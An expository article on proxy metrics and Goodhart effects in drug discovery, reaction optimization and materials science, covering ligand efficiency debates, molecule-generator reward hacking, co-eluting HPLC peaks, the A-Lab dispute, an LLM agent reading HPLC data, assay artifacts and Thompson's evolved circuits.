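N is the number of atoms other than hydrogen, and the factor 1.37 converts a tenfold change in potency into kilocalories per mole. Suppose compound A has a pIC50 of 7 and a logP of 2, and compound B has a pIC50 of 8 and a logP of 4.5. A search that maximizes potency would choose B, which is ten times as potent. But B is also about 300 times as lipophilic, so its lipophilic efficiency is only 3.5 (8 − 4.5), compared with 5 (7 − 2) for A. Hann reports a recommended lipophilic efficiency above 5.

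In *The role of ligand efficiency metrics in drug discovery*, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) found that recent oral drugs often have very high ligand efficiency for their targets, and argued that optimizing such metrics could slow the growth in molecular size and lipophilicity. In the larger comparison by Leeson's group, 96% of the drugs scored better than the typical competitor on at least one of the two metrics. For the most recent drugs, however, potency alone distinguished them from competitors at least as well as the metrics did.

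Kenny (2019), in *The nature of ligand efficiency*, objects that ligand efficiency depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. For example, one compound might have 10 atoms and a dissociation constant of one millimole per liter, and another 20 atoms and a constant of one micromole per liter. In moles per liter, the negative logarithms are 3 and 6, and dividing by the number of atoms gives both compounds a score of 0.3. In millimoles per liter, the negative logarithms are 0 and 3 and the scores are 0 and 0.15, so the larger compound is now more efficient even though neither molecule has changed. Kenny recommends asking how much affinity each added atom brings, because the unit cancels when one affinity is subtracted from another. Here the difference is 3 log units for 10 added atoms in any unit.

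Lipophilic efficiency avoids this problem because changing the unit shifts every compound's score by the same amount. For compounds that carry little electric charge, it also has a physical meaning, since it measures how readily the compound moves from octanol into the protein. Kenny adds that having a physical meaning does not guarantee useful predictions.

Murray, Erlanson and colleagues (2014) defended ligand efficiency against a different critic, Shultz, who had called it mathematically invalid. Shultz had noted that the same chemical change affects the score of a small molecule more than that of a large one. In one pair of examples, enlarging a ring by one atom made each compound roughly ten times weaker, but ligand efficiency fell from 0.66 to 0.53 in the smaller compound and only from 0.33 to 0.28 in the larger. Murray and colleagues replied that any ratio behaves this way. A slow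 stretch through town lowers a car's average fuel efficiency more on a short trip than on a long one, yet people still accept miles per gallon as a valid measure.

That answers Shultz, but not Kenny's point about units. By convention, everyone calculates ligand efficiency in moles per liter, so two laboratories will get the same number for the same compound. But how a small compound ranks against a large one still depends on that choice of unit. This matters little within a series of compounds of similar size, and most decisions late in a project are between such compounds.

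### Trends that averaging exaggerates

Rules about size and lipophilicity often rest on charts of averages. Kenny and Montanari (2013), in *Inflation of correlation in the pursuit of drug-likeness*, warn that averaging groups of compounds before analysis makes a weak trend look strong. Practical Fragments' *Beware correlation inflation* (2013) describes their reanalysis of public data relating solubility to the share of a molecule's carbon atoms that have only single bonds. The correlation was 0.972 for the grouped data but 0.247 for the individual compounds, where it explained only 6% of the variation.

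If two properties have a correlation of 0.25 across 10,000 compounds, and we sort the compounds by one property into ten equal groups and average both properties within each group, the correlation between the averages is about 0.99. With ten compounds in each group, it would be about 0.6. A larger data set therefore makes the correlation in the chart look stronger without making the rule any more useful for choosing between two compounds.

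Some of Hann's evidence on selectivity has this weakness. In his chart of 2,133 compounds, greasier ones hit more unintended proteins. Kenny notes that the chart counts a hit whenever a compound at 10 micromolar blocks at least 30% of a protein's activity, which is a poor guide to the effects of a drug whose unbound concentration in the blood peaks at 0.1 micromolar. Two similar studies also gave conflicting results on whether larger molecules hit more or fewer proteins.

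Murray and colleagues accept that many good drugs break the usual limits, and they say the belief that such compounds fail more often needs critical examination. A weak average trend may still be useful to a company with hundreds of projects, but it's a poor reason to discard a particular compound once the team has measured its solubility and metabolism.

### When the correction becomes the target

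Corrected metrics have their own Goodhart effects. A fragment with 5 atoms and a pIC50 of 3 has a ligand efficiency of 0.82, while a drug with 30 atoms and a pIC50 of 8 has 0.37. An optimizer that maximized ligand efficiency alone would choose the fragment, even though its low potency means a patient would need very large doses.

Optimizing for lipophilic efficiency has the opposite problem of favoring compounds too polar to get through a membrane. Murray and colleagues illustrate this with two influenza drugs. Zanamivir, with a calculated logP of −5.6, was too polar to take by mouth, while oseltamivir, at 2.1, works as an oral drug. At equal potency, zanamivir's lipophilic efficiency would be 7.7 points higher.

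Even a sensible combination leaves out most of what can go wrong. Leeson and colleagues describe a project on the CGRP receptor in which chemists increased a hit's potency 100,000-fold while adding just one non-hydrogen atom and 0.8 units of logP. The project was exemplary at avoiding molecular obesity. All the clinical candidates were among the most ligand-efficient compounds known for the receptor, but the first two damaged patients' livers, and it took eight years to go from the first candidate to the successful drug.

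These metrics still seem useful as a warning about how a team is gaining potency, and Murray and colleagues recommend using them this way, alongside other measurements. They are less suitable as the scalar objective of an automated search. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Debunking the Idea that Ligand Efficiency Indices are Superior to pIC50* discusses a paper in which Bob Sheridan argues against training predictive models on such indices instead of on potency. Size and calculated logP can be computed directly from a compound's structure, so a model can predict an index well by getting those terms right, without predicting binding any better.

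### Molecule generators and their scores

A molecule generator is a program, often a neural network trained on known compounds, that proposes new structures. Reinforcement learning can adjust it to propose more structures with high scores. Since nobody has to make the molecules, the generator can try far more of them than a team of chemists could, so search pressure is much higher.

A common early test for these programs was penalized logP:

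$$J(m) = \log P(m) - \mathrm{SA}(m) - \mathrm{ring}(m)$$

For a molecule m, SA is an estimate of how hard it is to synthesize, and the last term penalizes rings of more than six atoms. Each carbon added to a chain raises the calculated logP by about 0.4 and adds little to the penalties. The highest-scoring molecule is therefore the longest chain the program allows, and the algorithms found it, although such a chain is more like the molecules in candle wax than like a drug. This is hardly a Goodhart effect, because researchers wanted a quick way to compare algorithms, and a higher logP was never a good proxy for a better drug.

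Docking scores are arguably closer to the goal. A docking program fits a molecule into a model of the protein and estimates how tightly it binds. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes docking as a crude score with known flaws that a generator can exploit. For example, a large greasy molecule can make many contacts in the calculation, and its score will be too high if the program gives too little weight to the factors that oppose binding. Chemists add grease because it tightens binding, but a generator can also get high scores for binding that would not occur.

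The third kind of score comes from a model trained on measured compounds. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, from 2019, drew attention to failures that the usual performance measures miss. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* describes the 2019 paper's main experiment. The researchers split a set of tested compounds in half and used a model trained on the first half to guide the generator. They trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. As the generator raised the score it was optimizing, both control scores fell behind, and the score from the model trained on the second half fell further behind. The molecules had drifted toward the active compounds in the first half, and their size and logP no longer matched those of known active compounds.

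Two models trained on identical data should agree about a good molecule, so part of the score must have come from quirks of one model. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021) attributes the problem to the predictive models rather than the generators. This seems right about where the error starts, and it suggests that better models would help. But the search still contributes to the problem, because the generator finds the molecules on which the models disagree. The control scores are also only predictions, so low ones are a reason to doubt the molecules, but only synthesis and testing could show that they don't work.

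### Keeping a generator near its data

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, studied reward hacking in the design of inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs block. Their generator had to improve three predicted properties: activity against EGFR, stability against metabolism, and passage through membranes. When the reliability of the predictions was not checked, the predicted values improved while the molecules moved far from the training data and from known EGFR drugs. This is the extremal form of the Goodhart effect.

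Their remedy, DyRAMO, rewards a molecule only if it resembles the training data for every property:

$$\text{Reward} = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every property } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here v_i is the desirability of the predicted value of property i, and w_i is the property's weight. The similarity s_i, from 0 to 1, compares the molecule with its closest match in the training data, and ρ_i is the minimum similarity required. If the minimums are too high, no molecule may satisfy all three, and if they are too low, the predictions become unreliable. DyRAMO therefore uses Bayesian optimization to choose the minimums, running the generator again for each combination it tries. The resulting minimums were 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane passage.

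The resulting molecules contained a structure typical of EGFR drugs, and one was an approved drug, which is better evidence than a high predicted score. But the method's reliability comes from staying close to known compounds, and a truly new kind of drug would receive a reward of zero. Resemblance to the data is also only a proxy for accuracy, since a small change to a molecule can sometimes destroy its activity. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) uses the uncertainty of the predictions to address the problem in generators that output molecules as text.

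In crystal design, fixing one flaw in a reward can create another. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) based its reward on a crystal's predicted stability relative to known competing materials. That comparison is unreliable where few competitors are known, so the researchers stopped giving any reward in those cases. This also removed any penalty, and the generator drifted toward such cases, including crystals made of a single element. The researchers then penalized every single-element crystal.

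The training also brought real progress, raising the share of crystals that a benchmark counted as metastable, unique and novel from 13.4% to 39.3%, even without the part of the reward meant to encourage creativity. The paper warns that the benchmark shares components with the reward, which makes the gain harder to interpret. A quantum-mechanical calculation was the only check not used in any reward.

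### Loops that make and test the molecules

Most of the evidence on molecular obesity comes from projects led by people, and most of that on generators comes from computational studies. Laboratories that automatically synthesize and test their own drug candidates have contributed little so far. Van den Broek and colleagues describe automated chemistry as in its infancy, though it already works well enough for closed-loop tests with some kinds of molecule, such as peptides. They also find that generative design has yet to show clear and consistent value in real drug projects.

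Such a loop should correct some of the generators' mistakes. If a docking program overrates a large greasy molecule, the assay will usually show that it is weaker than predicted, and the model will learn from the result. Molecular obesity is harder to correct this way because many greasy compounds really do bind tightly, and they can also produce false signals in screening assays. A loop that measured only potency would tend to keep making them. If its robots were limited to a few dependable reactions that join pieces together, its compounds might also get heavier, as they did for teams that relied on simple chemistry.

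van den Broek and colleagues recommend that experienced drug designers rate the proposed molecules and that the generator learn from their ratings. Their judgment covers much that a formula leaves out, such as whether a structure looks difficult to make or likely to break down in the body. But experienced designers also made the greasy compounds in Keserü and Makara's collection, often with the potency results in front of them and the rest of the data still to come. Ratings would probably be more useful if the designers gave them after seeing measured solubility and metabolism as well.

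## What spectroscopic and chromatographic readouts leave out

Chemists usually optimize a reaction for yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting material could give. They measure yield indirectly, using an instrument that records a signal, such as absorbed light, and software that converts the signal into a yield.

### From a reaction mixture to a yield

Much of this work uses flow reactors, where the mixture reacts as it travels through a heated tube. In *A Slug Flow Platform with Multiple Process Analytics Facilitates Flexible Reaction Optimization*, Wagner, Sagmeister and colleagues (2024) note that most automated searches in such reactors rely on chromatography alone, usually high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). In HPLC, a pump pushes a small sample through a column packed with fine particles. Compounds that cling more strongly to the particles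 leave later, so the compounds ideally come out one at a time.

A detector then shines ultraviolet light through the stream. How much light a compound absorbs follows the Beer–Lambert law:

$$A = \log_{10}\frac{I_0}{I} = \varepsilon\, c\, \ell$$

A is the absorbance, I₀ and I are the light's intensities before and after it passes through the stream, c is the compound's concentration, and ℓ is the path length. The absorptivity ε describes how strongly the compound absorbs at that wavelength and can differ widely between compounds.

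On a plot of absorbance against time, each compound appears as a peak. If n moles of it pass the detector at a flow rate F, the area of the peak is

$$\int A\,dt = \frac{\varepsilon\,\ell\,n}{F}$$

The area is therefore proportional to the amount, but the factor differs for every compound. To find the product's factor, a chemist calibrates by injecting known amounts of the pure compound and fitting a line to the areas. Many chemists also add a fixed amount of a second compound, called an internal standard, to every sample and use the ratio of the two peak areas, which cancels errors in dilution and injection volume.

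### When two compounds share a peak

The calibration is accurate only if the peak contains nothing but product. Suppose a by-product leaves the column at the same time as the product and absorbs three times as strongly. Conditions that give 80% product and 5% by-product then read as 80 + 3 × 5 = 95. Conditions that give 60% product and 20% by-product read as 60 + 3 × 20 = 120, so the optimizer ranks the worse reaction higher.

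A chemist would notice a yield of 120%, but an optimizer wouldn't flag it unless somebody had programmed a limit. Some loops also use relative peak areas, where a value of 120 is as plausible as 95. Less extreme errors look plausible even as yields. A mixture with 60% product and 13% by-product reads as 99%, which still ranks above 95%.

The absorbance reading rises whenever a molecule of product turns into a molecule of by-product that absorbs more strongly. Repeating the injection or calibrating more carefully with pure product doesn't correct this error. If the by-product forms only at high temperature, this is the extremal form of the Goodhart effect.

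Most HPLC detectors record a whole spectrum at every moment, which could help to reveal when a peak contains more than one compound. *Open-Source Chromatographic Data Analysis for Reaction Optimization and Screening* (Haas, Lübbesmeyer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual software reduces these spectra to absorbance at a single wavelength, and that some workflows keep only the area of the product peak. The paper's program, MOCCA, uses the full spectra. If a peak contains one compound, its spectrum keeps the same shape throughout. A change in shape suggests a second compound, and MOCCA then estimates how much of the peak belongs to each.

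Haas and colleagues tested MOCCA on simulated mixtures of a known product and an unknown impurity, with 1,000 mixtures at each of three levels of similarity between the two spectra. When the program separated an overlapping pair, its median error was below 2%. But it mistook the combined peak for a pure one in 24 of the mixtures with dissimilar spectra and in 118 of those with similar spectra. They consider these cases impossible to resolve by data analysis, so only a better separation on the column would help. Such misses matter disproportionately in an optimization loop, because a hidden impurity can only enlarge the peak, and the optimizer selects for large peaks.

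Better separation takes time, and when the team shortened the separation step from 2.5 minutes to 0.5, peaks that had been distinct merged. Anyone who wants a fast loop therefore has a reason to choose the settings most likely to hide a by-product. In the team's closed-loop search, the signal from an unexpected by-product overlapped with the product's, but MOCCA separated the two well enough for the loop to continue without human help.

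Infrared spectroscopy is much faster than HPLC. On the platform that Wagner's team built, an infrared instrument recorded a spectrum every five seconds, whereas HPLC typically takes 3 to 15 minutes. However, the infrared instrument doesn't physically separate the compounds, so a statistical model is needed to estimate how much of the signal comes from each one. Wagner's team used infrared to follow the process in real time and HPLC to quantify the product and impurities.

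### Yield, purity, productivity and waste

Even an accurate yield can favor the wrong conditions, because it is only one of several ways to judge a reaction.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Conversion | Share of the starting material that has reacted |
| Assay yield | Product in the mixture according to the instrument, as a share of the maximum |
| Isolated yield | Product that someone has separated and weighed, as a share of the maximum |
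| Purity | Share of the isolated material that is product |
| Selectivity | Amount of product relative to by-products |
| Space-time yield | Mass of product per hour for a given reactor volume, a measure of productivity |
| E-factor | Mass of waste per unit mass of product |
| Process mass intensity | Mass of all materials used per unit mass of product |

An in-line instrument can measure the assay yield but not the isolated yield. The two differ if the product is hard to separate or decomposes before it is isolated. *Automated Optimization of a Multistep, Multiphase Continuous Flow Process for Pharmaceutical Synthesis*, for example, bases all its yields on HPLC. Its optimizer found conditions for the first step that gave 65% 4-aminophenol and left the rest of the starting material unreacted. Over three hours the colorless product solution turned dark brown, which suggests that the product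 was reacting further, and a sample injected immediately would not show this change.

*Machine learning meets continuous flow chemistry* (Schweidtmann, Clayton and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the preferred conditions can depend on the measure being optimized. The team reacted 2,4-difluoronitrobenzene with morpholine and let an algorithm vary the reaction time, the excess of morpholine, the concentration and the temperature. The algorithm searched for a high space-time yield and a low E-factor together, and after 68 experiments it had found a Pareto front of 26 points. The most productive conditions made 13,120 kilograms of product per cubic meter of reactor per hour, with 1.6 kilograms of waste per kilogram of product, while the cleanest made 3,650 kilograms, with 0.2 kilograms of waste per kilogram of product.

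Along part of the front, shorter reaction times raised productivity with little extra waste. Once the reaction time reached its lower limit of 30 seconds, further gains required more morpholine, and waste rose steeply. A second reaction had a similar trade-off between productivity and purity. Its highest space-time yield, 331 kilograms per cubic meter per hour, came with 10.0% of an impurity. At the lowest impurity level, 2.2%, the space-time yield was 142.

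These waste figures are incomplete. An E-factor of 0.2 must exclude the solvent, because even at the highest concentration the team allowed, the ethanol would weigh about six times as much as the product. The figures also exclude purification, which Schweidtmann and colleagues expected to affect both measures significantly. Lapkin, one of the leaders of the 2018 work, argues with Zhang and Yaseneva in *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* (2026) that sustainability is not a property of a single product or process, since it also depends on factors such as supply chains and disposal.

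Optimizing for productivity alone can favor conditions that leave much of the starting material unreacted. Schweidtmann and colleagues cite an earlier search in which Moore and Jensen encountered this problem and solved it by adding a penalty for low conversion.

The choice of measure can also change which solvent looks best. In *Autonomous optimisation of biocatalytic reactions*, Takle, Cosgrove and Clayton (2025) used an enzyme to make an amide, with an enamine as the unwanted by-product. Dioxane gave complete conversion but a product-to-by-product ratio of only 5.76, while acetonitrile gave a ratio of 16.0 at 90% conversion. The optimizer settled on a third solvent, 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, which gave a 94% yield and was a compromise between conversion and product ratio.

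That compromise depended on a formula that scored each recipe by its normalized peak areas. A unit of by-product lowered the score about three times as much as a unit of product raised it. Takle and colleagues had worked backward to these weights from a result they liked in an earlier search that used only acetonitrile. The formula had no term for solvent hazards, although the team wanted to replace dioxane partly because of its health risks, so they would have had to overrule the score if dioxane had won.

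### Small reactors and large ones

Conditions that work well in a narrow tube can fail in a larger reactor. Heat escapes through the wall, and a tube of diameter d has a wall area of 4/d per unit of volume, so a tube 0.8 millimeters wide has a hundred times as much wall per liter as a pipe 8 centimeters wide. A reaction that stays at 60°C in the tube may overheat in the pipe and form more by-product. Mixing is also slower in the pipe, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. Without stirring, diffusion across the pipe would take 10,000 times as long. Solids that cause no trouble in an hour may block a reactor after a week. A purification method that suits a few grams, such as passing all the product through a chromatography column, can be far too expensive for tons.

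Molins, Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a problem with solids in *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling for the Industrial Synthesis*. They optimized a palladium-catalyzed reaction that makes an intermediate for sartans, a family of drugs for high blood pressure. They wanted low material cost and high productivity, and using less solvent improved both. The lower limit was initially 5 milliliters of solvent per gram of the limiting ingredient, but the team extended a range when the algorithm kept choosing its limit. One point on the final Pareto front used only 3 milliliters. At that concentration, sodium bromide, a salt the reaction produces, came out of solution.

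The small reactor did not clog, so the score remained good, but the team rejected the conditions as unsuitable for scale-up. This is good evidence that a search can push a reaction toward forming solids without any sign of it in the objective, but weaker evidence of an actual failure, because nobody ran those conditions in a larger reactor.

The team instead scaled up the cheapest conditions by a factor of five. The yield and the material cost of $0.95 per gram stayed the same, while production rose from 2.7 to 14 grams per hour. Wagner's team likewise found good agreement when it repeated three sets of conditions in a standard flow reactor. Small-scale optima can therefore hold after a modest increase in size. But the larger tube in the sartan work was still only 1.6 millimeters wide, so the scale-up hardly tested heat removal. The cost figure also covered only ingredients and solvents.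 Since the yield came from analyzing the crude mixture, any product lost in purification would raise the real cost per gram.

One of the two scores in the sartan search also depended on the choice of units. It subtracted productivity in grams per hour from cost in dollars per gram and weighted them equally. Costs were near 1 and productivities went up to 9.6, so productivity dominated the score. If the team had measured productivity in kilograms per hour, cost would have dominated instead. Kenny's objection to ligand efficiency applies here too.

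### The A-Lab dispute

Software can also misidentify what a laboratory has made. The A-Lab in Berkeley relies on X-ray diffraction to identify the powders its robots make. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern a candidate structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible. The fit also estimates each compound's share of the powder. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample.

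*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in Nature in November 2023, reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. Among the 36 products that the paper classed as full successes, they found at least one of four errors in 35:

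- In 18 cases the calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly.
- In 8 cases the paper had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24 cases nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and in most of these a known, disordered version of the compound existed.
- In 3 cases the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

The subtlest problem is distinguishing ordered compounds from disordered ones. In a predicted compound, magnesium and nickel atoms might each have their own fixed positions, while in the known compound they share the same positions at random. If two metals scatter X-rays almost equally, as tin and antimony do, the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns, so a good fit does not show which one is present. Five of the claimed compounds were probably disordered lead–antimony oxides that chemists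 had described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material has to test whether known ones would explain the pattern equally well.

They reconstructed the data for their own analysis from published plots, which lowered the data's quality, and they do not present their fits as definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, responded to early criticism in December 2023 with more data that, in Ceder's view, confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World reports that Ceder accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve on its own.

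Nature later published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "new" was meant as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team also re-analyzed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the result. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They removed one compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake.

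The correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. It is harder to settle how often the laboratory made the compound it intended, because one side finds errors in nearly every case and the other confirms nine out of ten. Part of this disagreement may depend on whether a disordered version of a predicted crystal counts as that crystal.

Leeman and colleagues trace the A-Lab's mistakes to unreliable automated fitting and the neglect of disorder, not to repeated attempts. The A-Lab did change the recipe and try again after a failed synthesis, which gave it more chances to pass a lenient test. But this was not a case of an optimizer exploiting its score, because the team had picked the targets in advance and the same errors could have occurred with a single powder mixed by hand.

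### An agent that reads two signals together

Letting software report that it has no answer can make automated interpretation safer, because an experimental loop can work around a missing value more easily than a wrong one. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tried this approach with an agent, a language model that runs analysis tools and decides what to do with their output. A fixed program had calculated a measure of optical quality for 183 of 203 gallium oxide films and failed on the other 20. The agent obtained values for 16 of these by adjusting the program's settings within limits. It returned no value for the remaining four because their spectra did not support a reliable one.

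In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues gave an agent a real HPLC instrument with absorbance and mass detectors and asked it to find the best way to turn p-toluidine into an orange azo dye. Chemists prepared 24 reactions (six oxidants at four doses each) and four controls. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants.

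Potassium permanganate was the best oxidant for making the dye. Two hypochlorite-based systems used up nearly all of the starting material, but even their best reactions gave less than a tenth as much dye as the best permanganate reaction. An optimization loop that maximized conversion would have picked the wrong oxidant.

The mass detector helped with shared peaks. A small share of carbon atoms are heavier than the rest, so a molecule's mass signal has satellites whose size depends on how many carbon atoms the molecule contains. In the weakest reactions, the satellites were not the size expected for the dye's 14 carbon atoms, which revealed that a carbon-rich impurity was leaving the column at the same time as the dye. The agent therefore reported the amount of dye in those reactions as an upper limit.

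Two samples had no peak for the internal standard, which every sample should have contained. They had probably never reached the measurement plate properly, and neither gave usable data. Without the internal standard, the missing product could have been mistaken for a failed reaction. The team also left a third sample out of the absorbance results because it looked unreliable.

Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data. The team then made the dye by another route, and it behaved the same way on the instrument. When the peaks were integrated separately with the manufacturer's software, permanganate again came out far ahead. This support is much stronger than the A-Lab's fits had at first, but the task was easier because the dye was a known compound that the team could make for comparison.

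People had prepared all the reactions beforehand, so the agent did not run a full optimization loop. To test how well it chose measurements, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with a limit on the number of injections. The agent typically reached the best reaction at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. They did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization or a simple fixed rule, either of which might have done as well.

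The ranking may be unreliable. On a scale where the best reaction scored 100, the four permanganate doses scored 30, 78, 27 and 100, in order of increasing dose. The manufacturer's software gave the same uneven pattern, so the agent probably did not misread the peaks. But both methods used the same samples, and the team ran each reaction only once, so something may have gone wrong in one of the wells.

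Calibration with the pure dye showed that the score of 100 corresponded to a yield of about 30%. The winning reaction used four times as much permanganate as the runner-up but made only 29% more dye, so it used about three times as much oxidant per gram of dye. A search that also accounted for waste might well have ranked the runner-up higher.

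## Instrument artifacts and scores that rise without physical improvement

An impurity hidden in a chromatography peak is one kind of artifact. Every laboratory has artifacts, and many do little harm. For example, if a voltmeter reads 5 millivolts too high for every catalyst, the best catalyst still ranks first.

Selection enriches an artifact when the winners have it more often than the candidates in general. This takes no intelligence, since sorting a spreadsheet by the measured value is enough. The degree of enrichment is

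$$E = \frac{P(\text{artifact} \mid \text{selected})}{P(\text{artifact})}$$

and it is 1 for an artifact that is merely present.

An agent seeks out an artifact when it can distinguish the score from the goal and chooses an action because it raises the score, whether or not it serves the goal. A high E is not evidence of this, so testing for it requires an experiment on the agent. For example, an experimenter could tell the agent that an action has no physical benefit and see whether it takes the action anyway.

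### Compounds that fool the assay

Drug screens offer the clearest examples of enrichment. Some compounds clump together in water into tiny particles, and enzyme molecules that stick to them stop working. The assay correctly records a drop in enzyme activity, but the compound has not bound to the enzyme the way a drug would. Such a compound can appear to inhibit many unrelated enzymes. A little detergent usually breaks up the particles, so chemists suspect clumping when detergent removes the inhibition.

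Suppose a library of 100,000 compounds contains 1,000 that clump and 100 that truly inhibit the enzyme. If the assay flags 80% of the clumping compounds, 90% of the inhibitors and nothing else, it produces 800 false hits and 90 real ones. The false hits are only 0.8% of the compounds tested, but they make up 90% of the hits. Since clumping compounds are 1% of the library, E is 90.

Selection can enrich or remove optical artifacts, depending on whether the optimizer favors dimmer or brighter samples. Many assays use a reaction that gives off light or makes a fluorescent product, and treat a dimmer sample as a sign of inhibition. In these assays, a colored compound that absorbs the light looks like an inhibitor. A fluorescent compound brightens the sample, so the assay tends to miss it even if it inhibits the enzyme. In assays where inhibition makes the sample brighter, fluorescent compounds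 look like inhibitors, and colored inhibitors tend to be missed.

Further rounds of design can make the problem worse. Greasy compounds tend to clump more readily, so a team that starts from a hit that clumps and makes it greasier may see measured potency rise for several rounds. This can happen even though nobody is trying to produce artifacts and the chemists would gladly eliminate them.

### Platinum and stray ammonia

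Electrochemists often test a hydrogen-evolution catalyst in a cell with a platinum counter electrode, which completes the circuit. In acid, a little platinum can dissolve from this positive electrode and plate onto the negative catalyst. Platinum is one of the best hydrogen-evolution catalysts, and a layer one atom thick weighs only about half a microgram per square centimeter. A mediocre material can therefore seem to improve over a few hours of testing because platinum is slowly coating it.

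Platinum contamination can change how samples rank because they don't all pick up the same amount. Rougher samples have more surface to coat, and longer conditioning gives the platinum more time to deposit. An optimizer that controls roughness or conditioning time could raise its score by increasing either one, and it would select the recipes that collect the most platinum.

In a closed loop, the order of the tests can also bias the results. If the machine reuses its acid and dissolved platinum builds up over the campaign, later samples score better than earlier ones regardless of composition. Because the optimizer tests the recipes it ranks highest mostly late in the campaign, the surrogate model attributes the improvement to those recipes. Repeating one reference sample at intervals would reveal the drift. A graphite counter electrode, or a membrane between the two halves of the cell, prevents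 much of the contamination.

Ammonia contamination causes a similar problem in nitrogen reduction, which aims to make ammonia from nitrogen gas with electricity under mild conditions. The amounts produced are often tiny, and ammonia is also present in air, in human breath, on gloves and in some membranes. A catalyst that makes 1 microgram an hour for two hours in 50 milliliters of liquid raises the concentration by 0.04 milligrams per liter. A background of 0.1 milligrams per liter would be 2.5 times that amount.

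A steady ammonia background adds the same amount to every reading, and a blank run can measure it. Ammonia that varies with the recipe is a greater danger to a search. Chemists often make catalysts from metal nitrates, and leftover nitrate turns into ammonia far more easily than nitrogen gas does. A catalyst that contains nitrogen may also release ammonia as it decomposes. A search for high ammonia readings could therefore settle on the recipes that leave the most nitrate behind.

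Running the catalyst under argon should reveal ammonia that comes from the catalyst, but not ammonia from impurities in the nitrogen supply. To check for those impurities, researchers use nitrogen-15, a heavier isotope, and test whether the ammonia contains it. The nitrogen-15 gas must also be purified, because it can already contain ammonia or nitrogen oxides made with the same isotope.

### You get what you screen for

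In directed evolution, researchers make many mutants of an enzyme, keep the ones that score best, mutate those and repeat. People in the field say that you get what you screen for. Many screens replace the molecule of interest with a stand-in that turns yellow when the enzyme cuts it, because color is easy to measure in thousands of samples. After several rounds, the enzyme may be much better at cutting the stand-in but no better at cutting the molecule of interest.

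The cells can also make more enzyme. If each of five rounds raises production by 50%, the yellow signal grows almost eightfold even though no enzyme molecule works faster. The rounds have then selected for a real property that the experimenters did not want, or at least not on its own. This is not strictly an artifact, because the instrument measures the signal correctly every time.

Unlike screening a fixed library, directed evolution can also produce false hits that were not present at the start. Mutation keeps creating new variants, and small advantages add up over the rounds, so new ways of scoring well can appear partway through.

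### Circuits that evolved around their measurements

Researchers who evolved electronic circuits on real hardware in the 1990s encountered the same problem. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a reconfigurable chip, whose connections and logic functions can be rewritten by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, without a clock. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 strings and tested each one on the chip for five seconds.

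The score compared the circuit's average output for the two tones:

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left| k_1 \sum_{1\,\text{kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{10\,\text{kHz}} i_t \right|$$

Here i_t is the output voltage that an analog integrator summed over test tone t, and there were five tones of each frequency. With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, the search got stuck on circuits that passed the input straight to the output. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so these useless circuits earned a small score from a measurement error. Thompson chose the constants so that a direct connection would score zero. The two constants differ by less than 1%, which suggests how small an artifact can trap a search when nothing else in the population scores better.

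After about 4,100 generations, the circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected its performance. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with neighboring cells.

Thompson then loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type. It worked over the 10 °C range the population experienced during evolution, but made occasional errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C.

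The circuit did distinguish the tones on its own chip, although people often describe the result as evolution cheating. The score was accurate for that chip but a poor guide to how the circuit would behave elsewhere. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures. *Evolution in Materio* describes a related case, in which an evolved oscillator produced a saw-tooth wave where the digital hardware should have given a square wave. The paper attributes this to a score that never required the logic to behave digitally.

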